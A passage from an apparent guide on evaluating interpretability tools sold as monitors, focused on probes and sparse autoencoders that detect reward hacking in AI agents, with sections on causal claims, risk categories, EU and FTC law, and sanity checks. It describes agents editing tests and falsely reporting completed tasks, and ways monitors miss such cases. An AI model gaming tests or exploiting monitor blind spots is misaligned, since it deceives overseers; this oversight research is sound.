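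The reported property should be conduct that a person can recognise in the record of a run, such as editing the tests, rather than an intention to cheat. The action on a negative reading is easy to overlook because it is often to do nothing. If the team stops reading unflagged records altogether, nobody will discover what the monitor misses. An action for unclear readings matters because a tool that always returns yes or no will do so even on inputs that nobody has tested. A list of exclusions, like contraindications in medicine, could rule out using the monitor on conversations in other languages or on models that a developer has trained on the monitor's scores.

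### Splitting a headline into testable claims

Goodfire's headline claim that models know when they are reward hacking combines claims about correlation, causation and detection. In the text, the company puts "know" in quotation marks and describes a signal that "accompanies" reward hacking, which is a more modest claim about correlation.

To support the correlation claim, a vendor has to show that the signal is stronger in cheating runs than in comparable honest ones that played no part in fitting the probe. The vendor also has to specify what the model supposedly knows. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) distinguishes a model's assessment of whether a solution is correct, its prediction of whether the flawed reward will accept the solution, and its reasoning about how to exploit the difference between the two. Evidence that a probe detects one of these does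 not show that it detects the others. The study reads activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model starts to answer. A probe that reads them later may only detect cheating-like text that the model has already written, which an ordinary text filter could also do.

A causal claim requires an intervention. *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States* (2026) changes the activations while the model runs, using a ← a − α·d, where a is the activations at one layer, d is the reward-hacking direction and α is the strength of the change. It then compares the altered runs with unaltered ones, counting exploits, falsely reported completions and successfully finished tasks. Counting successes is essential because a large enough α could stop the cheating by leaving the model unable to do the tasks.

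*Breaking Bad* (2026) uses the same kind of intervention, steering, to test whether a model's internal sense that a task is going badly leads it to cheat. The researchers built the steering direction without any examples of cheating. Its reading rises with the number of failures in a message but not with the number of seconds a test run took, so it does not just track larger numbers in the text. The paper reports that this state drives reward hacking. This is evidence about why models cheat, but it does not show that they know they are cheating.

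A cause of cheating can also be a poor alarm for it. Suppose 400 of 1,000 runs go badly, and going badly raises the chance of cheating from 2% to 10%. A monitor that flagged every run going badly would catch 40 of the 52 cheating runs, but 360 of its 400 flags would be false alarms. A signal that has no influence on the model's choice can still be a good alarm if it reliably appears whenever the model cheats. A buyer therefore needs proof of causation to remove the cause of the cheating, but not to monitor for it.

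The evidence for the detection claim is a pair of error rates, measured at the stated threshold on the stated inputs. *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States* scores prediction separately from steering and keeps all the data from one episode together, so that no probe is trained and tested on parts of the same run. It also reports recall at fixed flagging budgets, which is the share of true cases caught when reviewers have time for only a set number of flags. It treats results based on too few positive or negative cases as unstable.

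The choice of comparison cases matters as much as their number. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) tests whether a direction separates passages in which a model hacks from passages in which it declines to. This comparison is demanding because a model that notices a shortcut and rejects it probably also represents the idea of cheating, so a probe that detected only the topic would flag both. The researchers built 16 probes, one at every fourth layer. A vendor who picks the best of 16 needs to score it again on fresh data, because luck probably raised its first score.

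### Falsifiable, reproducible and predictive claims

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes three standards for any claim about a model's internals. A claim is falsifiable if a targeted test or intervention could in principle prove it wrong. It is reproducible if repeated analyses find the same mechanism and the interpretation still holds when the inputs change. It is predictive if it specifies beforehand what the model will do under new conditions.

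They illustrate the standards with a model that translates English into Spanish and must choose a gender for "the doctor". Suppose that in the available data every doctor is male and every man is a doctor, and that one neuron is active whenever the model chooses the masculine form. The neuron may respond to the profession, which would suggest bias, or it may respond to male people. Both interpretations fit the data, but they predict different results for a female doctor or a male nurse. Similarly, "cheating" and "text about tests" may always occur together in a vendor's examples. An honest run in which the agent repairs a faulty test would help tell them apart.

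Lee and colleagues rate four families of methods against the standards, and none meets all three.

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention | No | No | No |
| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

A concept bottleneck model bases its predictions on concepts that experts have named, so an expert can correct a concept and see whether the prediction improves. This worked for predicting arthritis from knee X-rays, but the concepts do not transfer easily to other tasks. Attention displays, which show how much weight a model gives to each earlier token, can suggest ideas but seldom produce a refutable claim. SAEs score badly on reproducibility because their features depend on the training data. In one case, a refusal feature that researchers had identified in chat data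 failed to generalise to ordinary web text. Changing an SAE feature may also affect several behaviours at once, or work on one input and fail on a similar one.

These ratings are judgements in a position paper, not measurements. The "yes" for probes does not show that a probe is accurate, since one meant to detect cheating may reproducibly detect long transcripts instead. The many "maybes" are more useful to a buyer, because they suggest that a method's standing depends on the claim. A vendor can turn an SAE label into a falsifiable claim by stating which behaviour will change, and by how much, when someone suppresses the feature.

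### Matching the evidence to the stakes

Some uses justify more effort than others. The IMDRF's *Software as a Medical Device* (2014) sorts medical software into four categories, from I (low impact) to IV (very high impact), based on how important the information is to the decision and how severe the patient's situation is. The information may lead directly to treatment or diagnosis, guide the next step, or inform without triggering any action soon. The situation may be critical, serious or non-serious, depending partly on whether the user has a realistic chance to notice a wrong output before it does harm.

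For AI models, a critical situation could be one where an error may contribute to grave or irreversible harm. In a serious situation, people could normally detect and reverse the harm. In a non-serious situation, an error mostly wastes engineers' time. The categories in this adapted grid come from the IMDRF, but the examples are new.

| Situation | The reading triggers the action | The reading guides the next step | The reading is background |
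|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV: a developer releases a powerful model because the tool found no hidden fault | III: the reading helps decide which dangers to test for before release | II: the release file mentions the reading, but the decision depends on other tests |
| Serious | III: a monitor automatically stops an agent that works on customers' systems | II: the monitor sends suspicious runs to a human reviewer | I: the team receives a monthly summary of scores |
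| Non-serious | II: a tool automatically removes training examples from a small experimental model | I: an engineer uses a reading to choose the next debugging experiment | I: a researcher browses features out of curiosity |

Debugging usually falls into category I because the engineer will check the tool's lead anyway. The vendor's intended-use statement and basic reliability measurements are enough for this category. Continuous monitoring falls into II or III, depending on whether a person reviews a flag before anything happens. Category II should add error rates on the buyer's own records, and category III should add a trial under working conditions that includes deliberately difficult cases. A release approval that depends on the tool belongs in category IV, which should also require independent replication and evidence that the tool improves decisions. The 2014 framework does not prescribe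 evidence for each category, but under the IMDRF's 2017 guidance, the amount of independent review should also increase with the risk.

Three of the IMDRF's rules prevent buyers from setting the category too low. Software with several uses takes the highest category that any of them would receive. The maker must reconsider the category whenever the intended use changes, which matters when a company buys a tool for debugging and a year later uses it to help justify a release. According to the IMDRF's 2025 document, makers should categorise a product before taking its safeguards into account. Because there is no agreed way to calculate how likely software is to fail, the document suggests assuming that it will. A buyer can do the same by assuming that the monitor misses every cheating run for a month and working out who would notice.

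### Does demanding evidence keep useful tools off the market?

Critics can reasonably object that such demands favour large companies and delay tools that would make AI safer. If two engineers each spend 20 minutes on each of 300 records, labelling takes 200 hours. That is five weeks' work for one employee, a much greater burden for a five-person startup than for a large AI developer. Meanwhile, models run without a monitor that might have caught a problem.

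European legislators have accepted a version of this argument. The recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the EU's AI Act, acknowledge that delays in technical standards and national arrangements made compliance more burdensome than expected. The amendments let all small and medium-sized companies use a simplified form of quality management previously open only to the very smallest. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, they also simplify documentation for small and mid-sized companies.

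Easing requirements for small companies makes more sense for paperwork than for evidence of accuracy. A startup's monitor may guard one of the world's most powerful models, and its errors are no less harmful because the vendor is small. It makes more sense to base the required evidence on the decision the tool will inform. A new vendor can then enter the market in category I at little expense, and the heavy costs arise only when someone wants to rely on the tool for a grave decision.

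This also answers much of the worry about delay. A monitor added to a company's existing checks can do little harm beyond false alarms and wasted time. The danger comes when the company removes another check because it trusts the monitor, so that is when to insist on strong evidence. Until then, the monitor can run and collect data. The IMDRF's 2017 guidance similarly describes makers using real-world data to support a wider intended use, and recommends collecting these data in the least burdensome way. Such data can also show that a product performs worse than its maker believed. For a monitor, this requires including a random sample of unflagged runs.

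The objection still partly holds for categories III and IV. A small vendor may be unable to get a leading model's activations or records of real incidents at any price. Large developers have both, and nobody requires them to produce a sales file for tools they build for their own use. Buyers can reduce this advantage by lending test data to outside vendors and by holding in-house tools to the same standard.

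### What the law already requires

The AI Act puts most of its documentation duties on the providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Article 11 requires technical documentation covering the system's intended purpose and testing. Article 13 requires instructions that include information on accuracy and help the organisation using the system to interpret its output. Article 86 gives people a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in certain decisions that significantly and adversely affect them. None of these articles requires an interpretability tool, but an employer that uses one to write the explanation will pass the tool's errors on to the applicant.

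The 2026 amendments postponed many of these duties. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the obligations for high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, now begin on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Those for AI in regulated products begin in August 2028. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* explains that the new dates cover Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain Articles 11 and 13.

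Article 86 is in a different chapter. The legal briefing *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes that the provisions legislators did not postpone began to apply on 2 August 2026, so its right to an explanation appears to be in force. The right's practical effect before December 2027 is doubtful, however, because it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems were postponed.

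How a vendor describes a tool can affect its legal status. Under the Act, a system's intended purpose depends partly on its promotional material, so cautious wording in the manual does not cancel stronger claims in advertising. According to the recitals of the amending regulation, a system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or mitigate risks to people's health and safety or to property. A monitor advertised as protection against dangerous movements by an industrial robot might therefore count as a safety component, and in some products as high-risk, while the same software sold only for improving performance would not.

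American law has no equivalent documentation duty for these tools, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on deceptive business practices, under which a company must have evidence for a factual advertising claim when it makes the claim. The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025) describes a case that resembles the sale of a probe. Workado sold a detector that it said could distinguish AI-generated text from human writing with over 98% accuracy, across all types of text. The FTC alleged that the underlying model had learned to classify only academic content, while customers were submitting marketing copy. Tests found that the detector was about 53% accurate on non-academic AI-generated text.

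An intended-use statement would have exposed the problem, because its inputs field would have required the vendor to name the kinds of text it had tested. The statement would also have clarified what "accuracy" meant. As worded in the FTC's notice, the 53% applies to AI-generated text, which would make it a measure of sensitivity and not of how often the detector labeled human writing as AI-generated.

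The case settled, so no court ruled on the allegations. According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues*, the FTC approved the final order on 28 August 2025. The order bars Workado from advertising the effectiveness of its detection products without competent and reliable evidence, and requires it to keep that evidence. The proposed order also required Workado to publish a description of its evidence within a day of making a claim. These terms bind only Workado, but the duty to substantiate claims applies to advertisers generally.

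It is unclear how much evidence is enough. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025) observed that the standards for AI performance claims were still developing and would probably require information about how a company trained and tested its model. The FTC acted only after Workado had put its product on sale, so a buyer who wants to see the evidence before relying on a tool has to require it in the contract.

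## Testing the tool where the right answer is known

Once a vendor has named the property its tool reports, an evaluator can check whether the tool measures that property correctly. Analytical validity requires this accuracy as well as agreement between repeated analyses. Accuracy is hard to test on a commercial model because nobody has an independent account of what the model computes. Researchers therefore construct cases in which they know the answer. They can run the tool on an untrained network, run it on a network in which they have planted a mechanism, or change one part of a network and compare the result with the tool's prediction. The test on an untrained network should come first, since it takes little effort and can reveal that a tool's output has little to do with the model.

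### Networks with nothing to find

The idea became well known through work on saliency maps, a form of input attribution that highlights the pixels behind an image classifier's decision. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested several kinds of map in two ways. First, they replaced a trained classifier's weights with random ones, layer by layer, and compared the new maps with the originals. Second, they shuffled the labels of the training images, trained a classifier until it had memorised over 95% of the wrong labels, and compared its maps with those of a classifier trained on the correct labels. If a map stays the same after either change, it cannot explain what the classifier learned.

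Plain gradients passed both tests, but guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as it works back through the network, failed. Its maps hardly changed even when every weight was random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without a trained model. Two other methods gave mixed results. Their maps still showed the outline of a bird after several layers were randomised, so someone judging them by eye would have missed that the signs of the scores no longer matched the originals. These signs indicate whether a pixel counted for or against the decision.

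A later reply, *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), found that these results depend on the images. Guided backpropagation passed on pictures built to contain several objects, only one of which determined the label. It highlighted the right object and produced a visibly different map for a random network. The method still fails on ordinary photographs, so a vendor should run empty controls on the kind of input the buyer will use.

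Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the same check to sparse autoencoders (SAEs). They fitted SAEs to models from Pythia, a family of open language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and to copies of those models with random weights. They sampled 100 features from each SAE. A language model wrote a label for each feature and used it to judge which marked words in other passages activated the feature. In the largest model, the scores for these judgments overlapped between the trained and random versions. Only a control that gave each word fresh random numbers every time it appeared scored near chance.

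The likely reason is that a random network's activations still carry information about the current word. An SAE can then find a feature that fires on "trainers" or "papers", which is easy to label, and the label predicts the feature's activations well. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of words, but the average label score did not show this difference. Heap and colleagues do not claim that SAEs learn nothing from trained models, and the gap between trained and random versions was wider in the smaller models. Still, their result means that a vendor's high average label score is weak evidence that its features reflect anything the model learned.

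Probes have a similar weakness. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. They found "active" regions because they ran many statistical tests without correcting for the number of tests. The same mistake is easy to make with an SAE. If a vendor tests 73,728 features, a typical number for a small model, for correlation with cheating at the usual 5% threshold, about 3,700 will pass by chance.

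Correcting for the number of tests solves that problem but not a deeper one, which is that a probe can do far better than guessing on a network that has learned nothing. The remedy in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is to repeat the whole analysis on B randomised networks and compute

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well as the real one) / (B + 1).

If 3 of 100 random networks match the real model's score, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or about 0.048, so even a small vendor can run a meaningful test.

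The paper applies this test to BERT, an early language model, using probes that classify film reviews as positive or negative. Probes on every layer of the trained model easily beat guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 random copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random copies. A third experiment used Pythia to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The word embeddings, the numbers that represent each token before the first layer, already explained about 45% of the variation. Random layers reduced the figure to about 38%, while the trained layers raised it slightly.

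Much of the information is present in the words themselves and survives a pass through random layers, so these results do not show that the trained layers lack it. A probe that works equally well on a random network may still be usable as an alarm, but an ordinary text classifier could probably do the same job, and the vendor has no grounds for saying that the probe reveals what the model has learned. The evidence for that claim is how much better the probe works on the trained model than on random ones.

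Other controls test narrower questions. Keeping the trained embeddings and randomising the remaining layers shows how much those layers add. Refitting a probe on shuffled labels shows whether it is memorising its examples. If it is, it will still fit them well but score at chance on new ones. Shuffling needs only stored activations and almost no compute.

### Networks with a planted answer

An empty control can show that a tool finds things that are not there. To test whether it also finds things that are there, researchers need a network whose mechanism they already know. They can build one by writing a short program and using a tool called Tracr to compile it into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench* that such networks are unlike anything that training produces, since most of their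 weights and activations are zero.

Their alternative is to train a new network to imitate the program's internal steps. They first assign each step to a part of the network. During training, they copy the value of a step from one input into a run on another, in both the program and the network, and penalise the network if its output differs from the program's. They also disturb the parts with no assigned step and penalise the network if its output changes. This produced 86 small transformers with known circuits. In 11 randomly chosen cases, removing components from these transformers had effects closer to those in a normally trained network than removing components from the compiled versions did.

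Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, used one such network alongside four ordinary language models, the largest of which has 8 billion parameters. MIB stands for Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. One of its two tracks scores methods for finding circuits, on tasks that include arithmetic, science questions and completing "Mary and John" sentences. Evaluators keep only the connections that a method selects and replace the activations on all the others with activations from a different input. They then compute

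faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)),

where m is the difference between the model's scores for two competing answers, C is the circuit, N is the full network and ∅ is the network with everything replaced. If the full network has a difference of 4, the fully replaced one −1 and the circuit 3, faithfulness is 4/5, or 0.8. Evaluators repeat the calculation at ten circuit sizes and measure how far the resulting curve lies from 1, so a method cannot do well simply by including nearly everything. Final scoring uses a private test set, which for the "Mary and John" task contains names that developers have never seen.

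Evaluators can compare the method's choices with the real circuit in the planted network. The score is the probability that the method ranks a random connection from that circuit above a random one outside it, so guessing gives about 0.5. The table shows Mueller and colleagues' results for the "Mary and John" task.

| Method | Planted circuit (higher is better) | GPT-2 Small (lower is better) | Qwen-2.5 (lower is better) |
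|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice of connections | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Replacing each connection in turn and measuring the effect | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Estimating those effects from gradients, with average activations as replacements | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| Averaging gradient estimates over several steps between two inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Comparing the vectors that components write and read, with no intervention | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

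The method in the second row did worse than chance on the planted circuit but was the best on GPT-2 Small. The last two methods tied on the planted circuit, but on Qwen one was almost perfect and the other barely beat a random choice. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the second method scored lower partly because it ran so slowly that they had to use fewer examples. The columns also measure different things. Nobody knows the true circuit in GPT-2 or Qwen, so the scores there reflect only behaviour. Even so, a vendor's success on one planted circuit is a poor predictor of how its tool will do on a natural model.

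Results from planted networks also call for caution because these networks are structurally simpler than natural ones. Gupta and colleagues train the rest of the network to have no influence on the answer, which leaves no backup routes. Natural networks often have several routes to the same answer, which makes their circuits hard to identify. Each planted network also performs only one task, so it has too few features to reproduce the crowding that SAEs are supposed to separate.

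MIB's other track tests whether a method can find a specific variable inside a model. Suppose a model adds two-digit numbers by carrying a one. In 17 + 25 the carry is 1, and in 30 + 47 it is 0. If a method has located the carry, copying it from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 42 to 32. The score is the percentage of such predictions that are correct. A method that learned its features using the hypothesised variable as a guide did best overall. SAE features did no better than individual neurons and often did worse. On multiple-choice questions, for example, the best score for locating the position of the right answer in Google's Gemma 2 was 93% with guided features, 84% with neurons and 65% with SAE features.

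No method found a convincing carry variable. The models may not use one, or the methods may have missed it. The benchmark cannot show which, because its answer key for natural models is itself a hypothesis. Later entrants have improved on some of the original scores. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports good results from combining several circuit-finding methods and filtering out components with unstable effects, and from using more flexible, non-linear methods to locate variables.

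SAEBench, a separate benchmark, covers only sparse autoencoders (SAEs). It measures, among other things, how well an SAE reconstructs activations, how well labels predict where features fire, and how accurately a single feature separates passages with a concept from those without it. It also tests editing: after someone changes the features for Paris to move the city to Japan, the model should output Japan as its country but still output French as its language. These measures are indirect because nobody has a list of a language model's true features.

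Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether good scores on such measures mean that an SAE has found real features. They first mixed 3,200 known features, some common and some rare, to make artificial activations of 100 numbers each. Four SAE designs each captured about 71% of the variation in the activations, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost all common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. The researchers had chosen two of the three weak designs partly for their leading results on SAEBench. A vendor who reports only reconstruction quality could therefore be selling an SAE that misses most rare features, which matters because dangerous behaviour is usually rare.

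They then trained SAEs on real language models while holding part of each SAE at or near its random starting values. On the main test model, the best of these partly trained SAEs scored 0.87 for label accuracy, compared with 0.90 for a fully trained SAE. It scored 0.69 against 0.72 for separating concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing.

Korznikov and colleagues somewhat overstate their result when they describe the partly random SAEs as matching the fully trained ones. Their figures come from whichever partly random version did best on each measure, and the one that did best at editing could still adjust its directions moderately. With fully fixed directions, the editing score fell to about 0.56. Across 30 comparisons, fully trained SAEs were significantly better at separating concepts in 21 and at editing in 20. Training helps, but a score of 0.90 means little unless the vendor also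 reports what a partly random SAE scores on the same test.

### Changing a component and watching the output

Activation patching is the standard way to test whether a component affects an answer. It needs two prompts that differ in one respect. In the earlier example about the shop, the clean prompt has John giving the drink, so the right answer is "Mary". In the corrupted prompt Mary gives it, so the right answer is "John". The experimenter runs the model on the clean prompt and saves its activations. The next step is to run it on the corrupted prompt while replacing the activation of one component, k, with its saved value. As Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, write it, the effect is

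Δ(k) = F(patched run on the corrupted prompt) − F(ordinary run on the corrupted prompt),

where F is a measure of the model's preference, such as its score for "Mary" minus its score for "John".

Suppose F is 3.0 on the clean prompt and −2.0 on the corrupted one, a gap of 5.0. Patching one component raises F to 1.5, so Δ is 3.5 and the patch restores 70% of the clean preference. Patching another raises F only to −1.8, so Δ is 0.2, or 4% of the gap. An experimenter would conclude that the first component matters for this task and the second does not.

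The result depends on choices that a vendor's report should state. If the vendor corrupts the prompt by adding random noise, the activations may be unlike any that the model normally produces, and the effect may be an artefact. The result also depends on F. A component that raises the scores for "Mary" and "John" equally would appear irrelevant if F is the difference between those scores, but important if F is the probability of "Mary" among all words. Lan and colleagues recommend trying several sets of prompts and reporting how much the results vary. They also note that large effects do not establish that a circuit is well defined. An evaluator should remove each component from the proposed circuit in turn and check that the explanation gets worse.

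### Why a large effect does not prove the cause

A vendor may want to infer from "patching this component restored 70% of the preference" that "this component is the reason the model answered Mary". Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, list three assumptions behind this inference. The named components must account for every route by which the information reaches the answer. Patching must not activate a route the model does not normally use. The measure F must capture the behaviour the claim is about. They call these identification assumptions, a term from economics for the conditions under which data can reveal a cause.

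*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* contains a miniature network in which the first assumption fails. The input is 0 or 1. Two components, A and B, each copy it, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. When the input is 0, the output is 0, and patching A with the value 1 changes the output to 1, so A restores 100% of the effect. But when the input is 1, switching A off leaves the output at 1, because B is enough. A customer who paid for a repair that removed A would see no change in the output.

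A alone and B alone explain the ordinary behaviour equally well and are the same size, so requiring the smallest possible circuit does not help. Testing both components with further interventions shows that the network uses two routes. For example, if B were the whole explanation, setting A to 1 when the input is 0 would not change the output, but it does. In a large model nobody knows beforehand which interventions will separate the routes, so a vendor that has found only one should say how it searched for others.

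The second assumption can fail when an experimenter patches only one direction within a component's activation. For example, a component might hold two numbers, u and w, which are (1, 0) on the clean prompt and (0, 0) on the corrupted prompt. Later layers use only w, which is the same on both prompts, so the difference in output must come from elsewhere in the model. If the experimenter copies the clean value along only the diagonal direction (1, 1), the numbers change from (0, 0) to (0.5, 0.5). Because w is now 0.5, the output changes, and the component appears to be a cause. Patching both numbers would have exposed the mistake, because it gives (1, 0), which leaves w at 0 and the output unchanged.

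Makelov and colleagues demonstrated a similar illusion in real models in 2024. According to Lin and Liu, patching the apparently correct direction for a known feature changed behaviour as expected, but so did activating a direction at right angles to it. The effect was real, but researchers could not tell from it which direction the model used.

Lin and Liu also examined how often researchers disclose such assumptions. None of the 10 papers they searched in full had a section on them, and only three included even a partial test of how sensitive their conclusions were. A larger check of 30 papers also found no such section, but its coders read only titles, abstracts and basic publication details, so they would have missed any in the main text. The sample of 10 was small, hand-picked and reviewed by a single coder, so it shows that some prominent work omits the assumptions but not how common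 the omission is.

They propose a remedy that suits vendors well: anyone who makes a causal claim should say that it is causal, name the method that supports it, list the assumptions with the evidence for each, test at least one, and explain how the conclusion would change if an assumption failed. The objection that interpretability is engineering, and that a tool only has to work, is fair for an alarm but not for a vendor who sells explanations of incidents or targeted repairs.

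### Features that miss cases and labels that claim too much

A feature can have a real effect and still be a bad detector of the property in its label. One cause is feature absorption, in which a general feature fails to fire in some cases because a more specific feature represents them instead. Suppose an SAE has one feature for editing any test file and another for editing files that use pytest, a Python testing tool. When an agent edits a pytest file, both should fire. But SAE training penalises the total strength of the active features. If the two features' directions are at right angles and each has a strength of 1, the total is 2. A single feature that points halfway between them can represent the same activation with a strength of √2, or about 1.4. Training therefore favours an SAE whose pytest feature also represents editing a test file, and whose general feature doesn't fire on pytest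 files.

The resulting misses are systematic. Imagine 400 passages in which an agent edits a test file, 100 of them involving pytest. The general feature fires on 285 of the other 300 but on only 5 of the pytest passages. It misses 95% of one of the most common kinds of test edit, even though its overall sensitivity is 72.5% (290/400). Lan and colleagues recommend measuring how many true cases a feature catches and using interventions to find out whether absorption explains the misses. A vendor should also report sensitivity separately for each important subtype.

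Automatic label scores are unlikely to reveal that a feature misses cases its label should cover. In the version Korznikov and colleagues used, each feature is tested on 50 passages that activate it and 50 random passages that do not. For a feature meant to detect edits to test files, if one in 1,000 of the random passages involves such an edit, only about one test in 20 will include a case the feature missed. To find misses, an evaluator has to start from passages that people have independently marked as containing the property.

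Labels can also be wrong about the cases in which a feature does fire. Lan and colleagues use the term "interpretability illusions" for plausible explanations that fail on broader or deliberately altered data. The usual labelling procedure makes them more likely because it relies on only a few passages, often the ones that activate the feature most strongly. In one of the random networks that Heap and colleagues studied, the labelling model described a feature as "Nouns representing individuals or entities possessing or having authority over something". Its three strongest examples were about the town of Starkville, a company called Stark Raving Solutions and the film character Tony Stark, so the feature had apparently responded to the letters "Stark".

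Features of trained models can get doubtful labels too. In the same study, a feature of the trained 6.9-billion-parameter model has a label about economic concepts, development and business, but all three of its strongest examples contain the word "Development". An evaluator could test the label on passages about inflation or wages that avoid the word, and on passages about child development that are unrelated to economics. If the feature fires only on the second set, the label is wrong.

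### The minimum results to ask for

The following results would give a buyer reasonable evidence of accuracy. The thresholds are suggestions, since no standards body has set any.

| Result | Applies to | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| The tool's score on the real model and on at least 20 randomised copies | Every tool | One or more random copies match the real model |
| The score on new examples after refitting on shuffled labels | Probes | The score stays clearly above chance |
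| The score of a partly random SAE on every measure the vendor quotes | SAEs | The trained SAE has no consistent advantage |
| Hits and false finds on several mechanisms that someone other than the vendor planted | Tools that claim to locate features or circuits | The tool does no better than a random choice, or succeeds on only one type of mechanism |
| The effect of changing the named component, compared with equally large changes elsewhere, and the effect on other tasks | Claims about causes and repairs | Unrelated changes have the same effect, or the model loses other abilities |
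| The assumptions behind each causal claim and a test of at least one | Claims about causes and repairs | The vendor has not looked for a second route to the same behaviour |
| Misses and false alarms for each label the buyer will rely on, by subtype, on text that played no part in writing the label | Probes, SAE features and text descriptions of activations | The tool misses a whole subtype or fires on lookalikes |

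A buyer who uses the tool only to suggest debugging experiments could accept just the first and last rows. If the vendor wants the tool's readings to count towards a release decision, it should supply every row that applies.

Access to the model will limit who can produce this evidence. Randomising a model means changing its weights, so a customer who rents a closed model has to ask the developer to run that test. Shuffling labels and testing individual labels require only recorded activations, which any vendor of a working tool already has. Developers can also plant a known answer by training a model to hide a behaviour, but such models are most useful for testing whether a tool helps auditors make better decisions.

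## Testing whether repeated analyses agree

Precision, the other half of analytical validity, has two parts. Repeatability is how closely results agree when one analyst reruns the same analysis with the same settings. Reproducibility is how closely they agree after a change that should not matter, such as a different analyst, a different random seed (the number that fixes a program's random choices) or a different but equally defensible setting. Suppose a vendor fits a cheating probe twice with different seeds, and each version flags 40 of 1,000 records. If only 25 records are on both lists, the other 15 that an engineer reads depend on which version is used, even if both versions have the same error rates.

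When repeated analyses disagree, at least one of them is wrong or incomplete. According to Lan and colleagues, two peer-reviewed papers reached contradictory conclusions about the mechanism behind one behaviour. A third paper later found that both were partly right but that their methods made their results impossible to compare. A buyer who had seen only one of the first two papers would not have known there was a conflict. Agreement, however, does not prove accuracy. Guided backpropagation, for example, produced almost the same map whether or not the network had learned anything.

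### One behaviour, thousands of analyses

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured how often defensible analyses of one behaviour disagree, using GPT-2 small's completion of "Mary and John" sentences. Mahale preregistered the study, fixing the plan and the pass marks before the main run. The analyses differed in seven choices: the search method, how components were switched off, how the text was corrupted, the evaluation metric, the size threshold, the wording of the prompts and the random sample of prompts. Every option came from published work. The software came from Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), who had found in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that seemingly insignificant changes in how researchers switch components off can greatly alter a circuit's score.

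One of the seven search methods crashed every time, which left 15,840 combinations of settings, or specifications. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the threshold rule. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short claim like those a company might file under the EU's AI Act. Each claim named the layers that contributed most (early, middle or late) and the size of the circuit (sparse, moderate or distributed), so there were nine possible claims.

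The flip rate is the probability that two analyses chosen at random give different claims:

F = 1 − Σ nᵢ(nᵢ − 1) / (N(N − 1)),

where N is the number of analyses and nᵢ is the number that give claim i. Suppose ten analyses split 6, 3 and 1. The number of ordered pairs that agree is 6×5 + 3×2 + 1×0 = 36, out of 10×9 = 90. The flip rate is 1 − 36/90, or 60%.

The flip rate in Mahale's study was 73.2%, and the highest possible rate with nine claims and this many analyses is about 89%. The most common claim, from 41.1% of the analyses, was that the behaviour depends on a distributed circuit mainly in the early layers. The second most common, from 28.5%, was that it depends on a sparse circuit mainly in the late layers. An engineer trying to repair the behaviour would look in different places depending on which claim the vendor reported.

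Standardising the settings helped less than one might expect.

| Pairs compared | Share that disagree |
|---|---|
| All pairs | 73.2% |
| Same search method | 70.2% |
| Same way of switching components off | 70.1% |
| Same evaluation metric | 59.4% |
| All pairs, with circuit size removed from the claim | 57.3% |
| Circuits of equal size, with size removed from the claim | 27.1% |

The last row is the most favourable to circuit discovery. Even when the claim names only the layers and both circuits have the same number of connections, more than a quarter of pairs disagree, above the 20% limit Mahale set in advance.

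Mahale also proposes a rule for deciding whether a claim is stable enough to file: the most common claim must account for at least a set share of all defensible analyses. Mahale tried shares of 95%, 90% and 80%, and the most common claim's 41.1% falls far short of all three. A regulator could apply the rule without deciding which settings are correct, because the company only has to declare the defensible settings and report how many lead to its claim.

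A weakness of the rule is that a vague enough claim will always pass. Circuits with 5,000 or more of the model's 32,491 connections all produced the same claim, but so did random sets of connections of that size, because sets that large touch every component. Circuits of equal size produced different claims only when they had 2,000 connections or fewer. A vendor could therefore pass by reporting circuits so large that they reveal almost nothing about the model.

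### How far the result reaches

The study has one author and covers one small, old model and one task. Mahale preregistered a repeat on another small model, Pythia-160m, but had not run it when the paper appeared. More than half of the specifications produced no claim, and one metric, used in a quarter of the specifications, supplied 52% of the surviving analyses.

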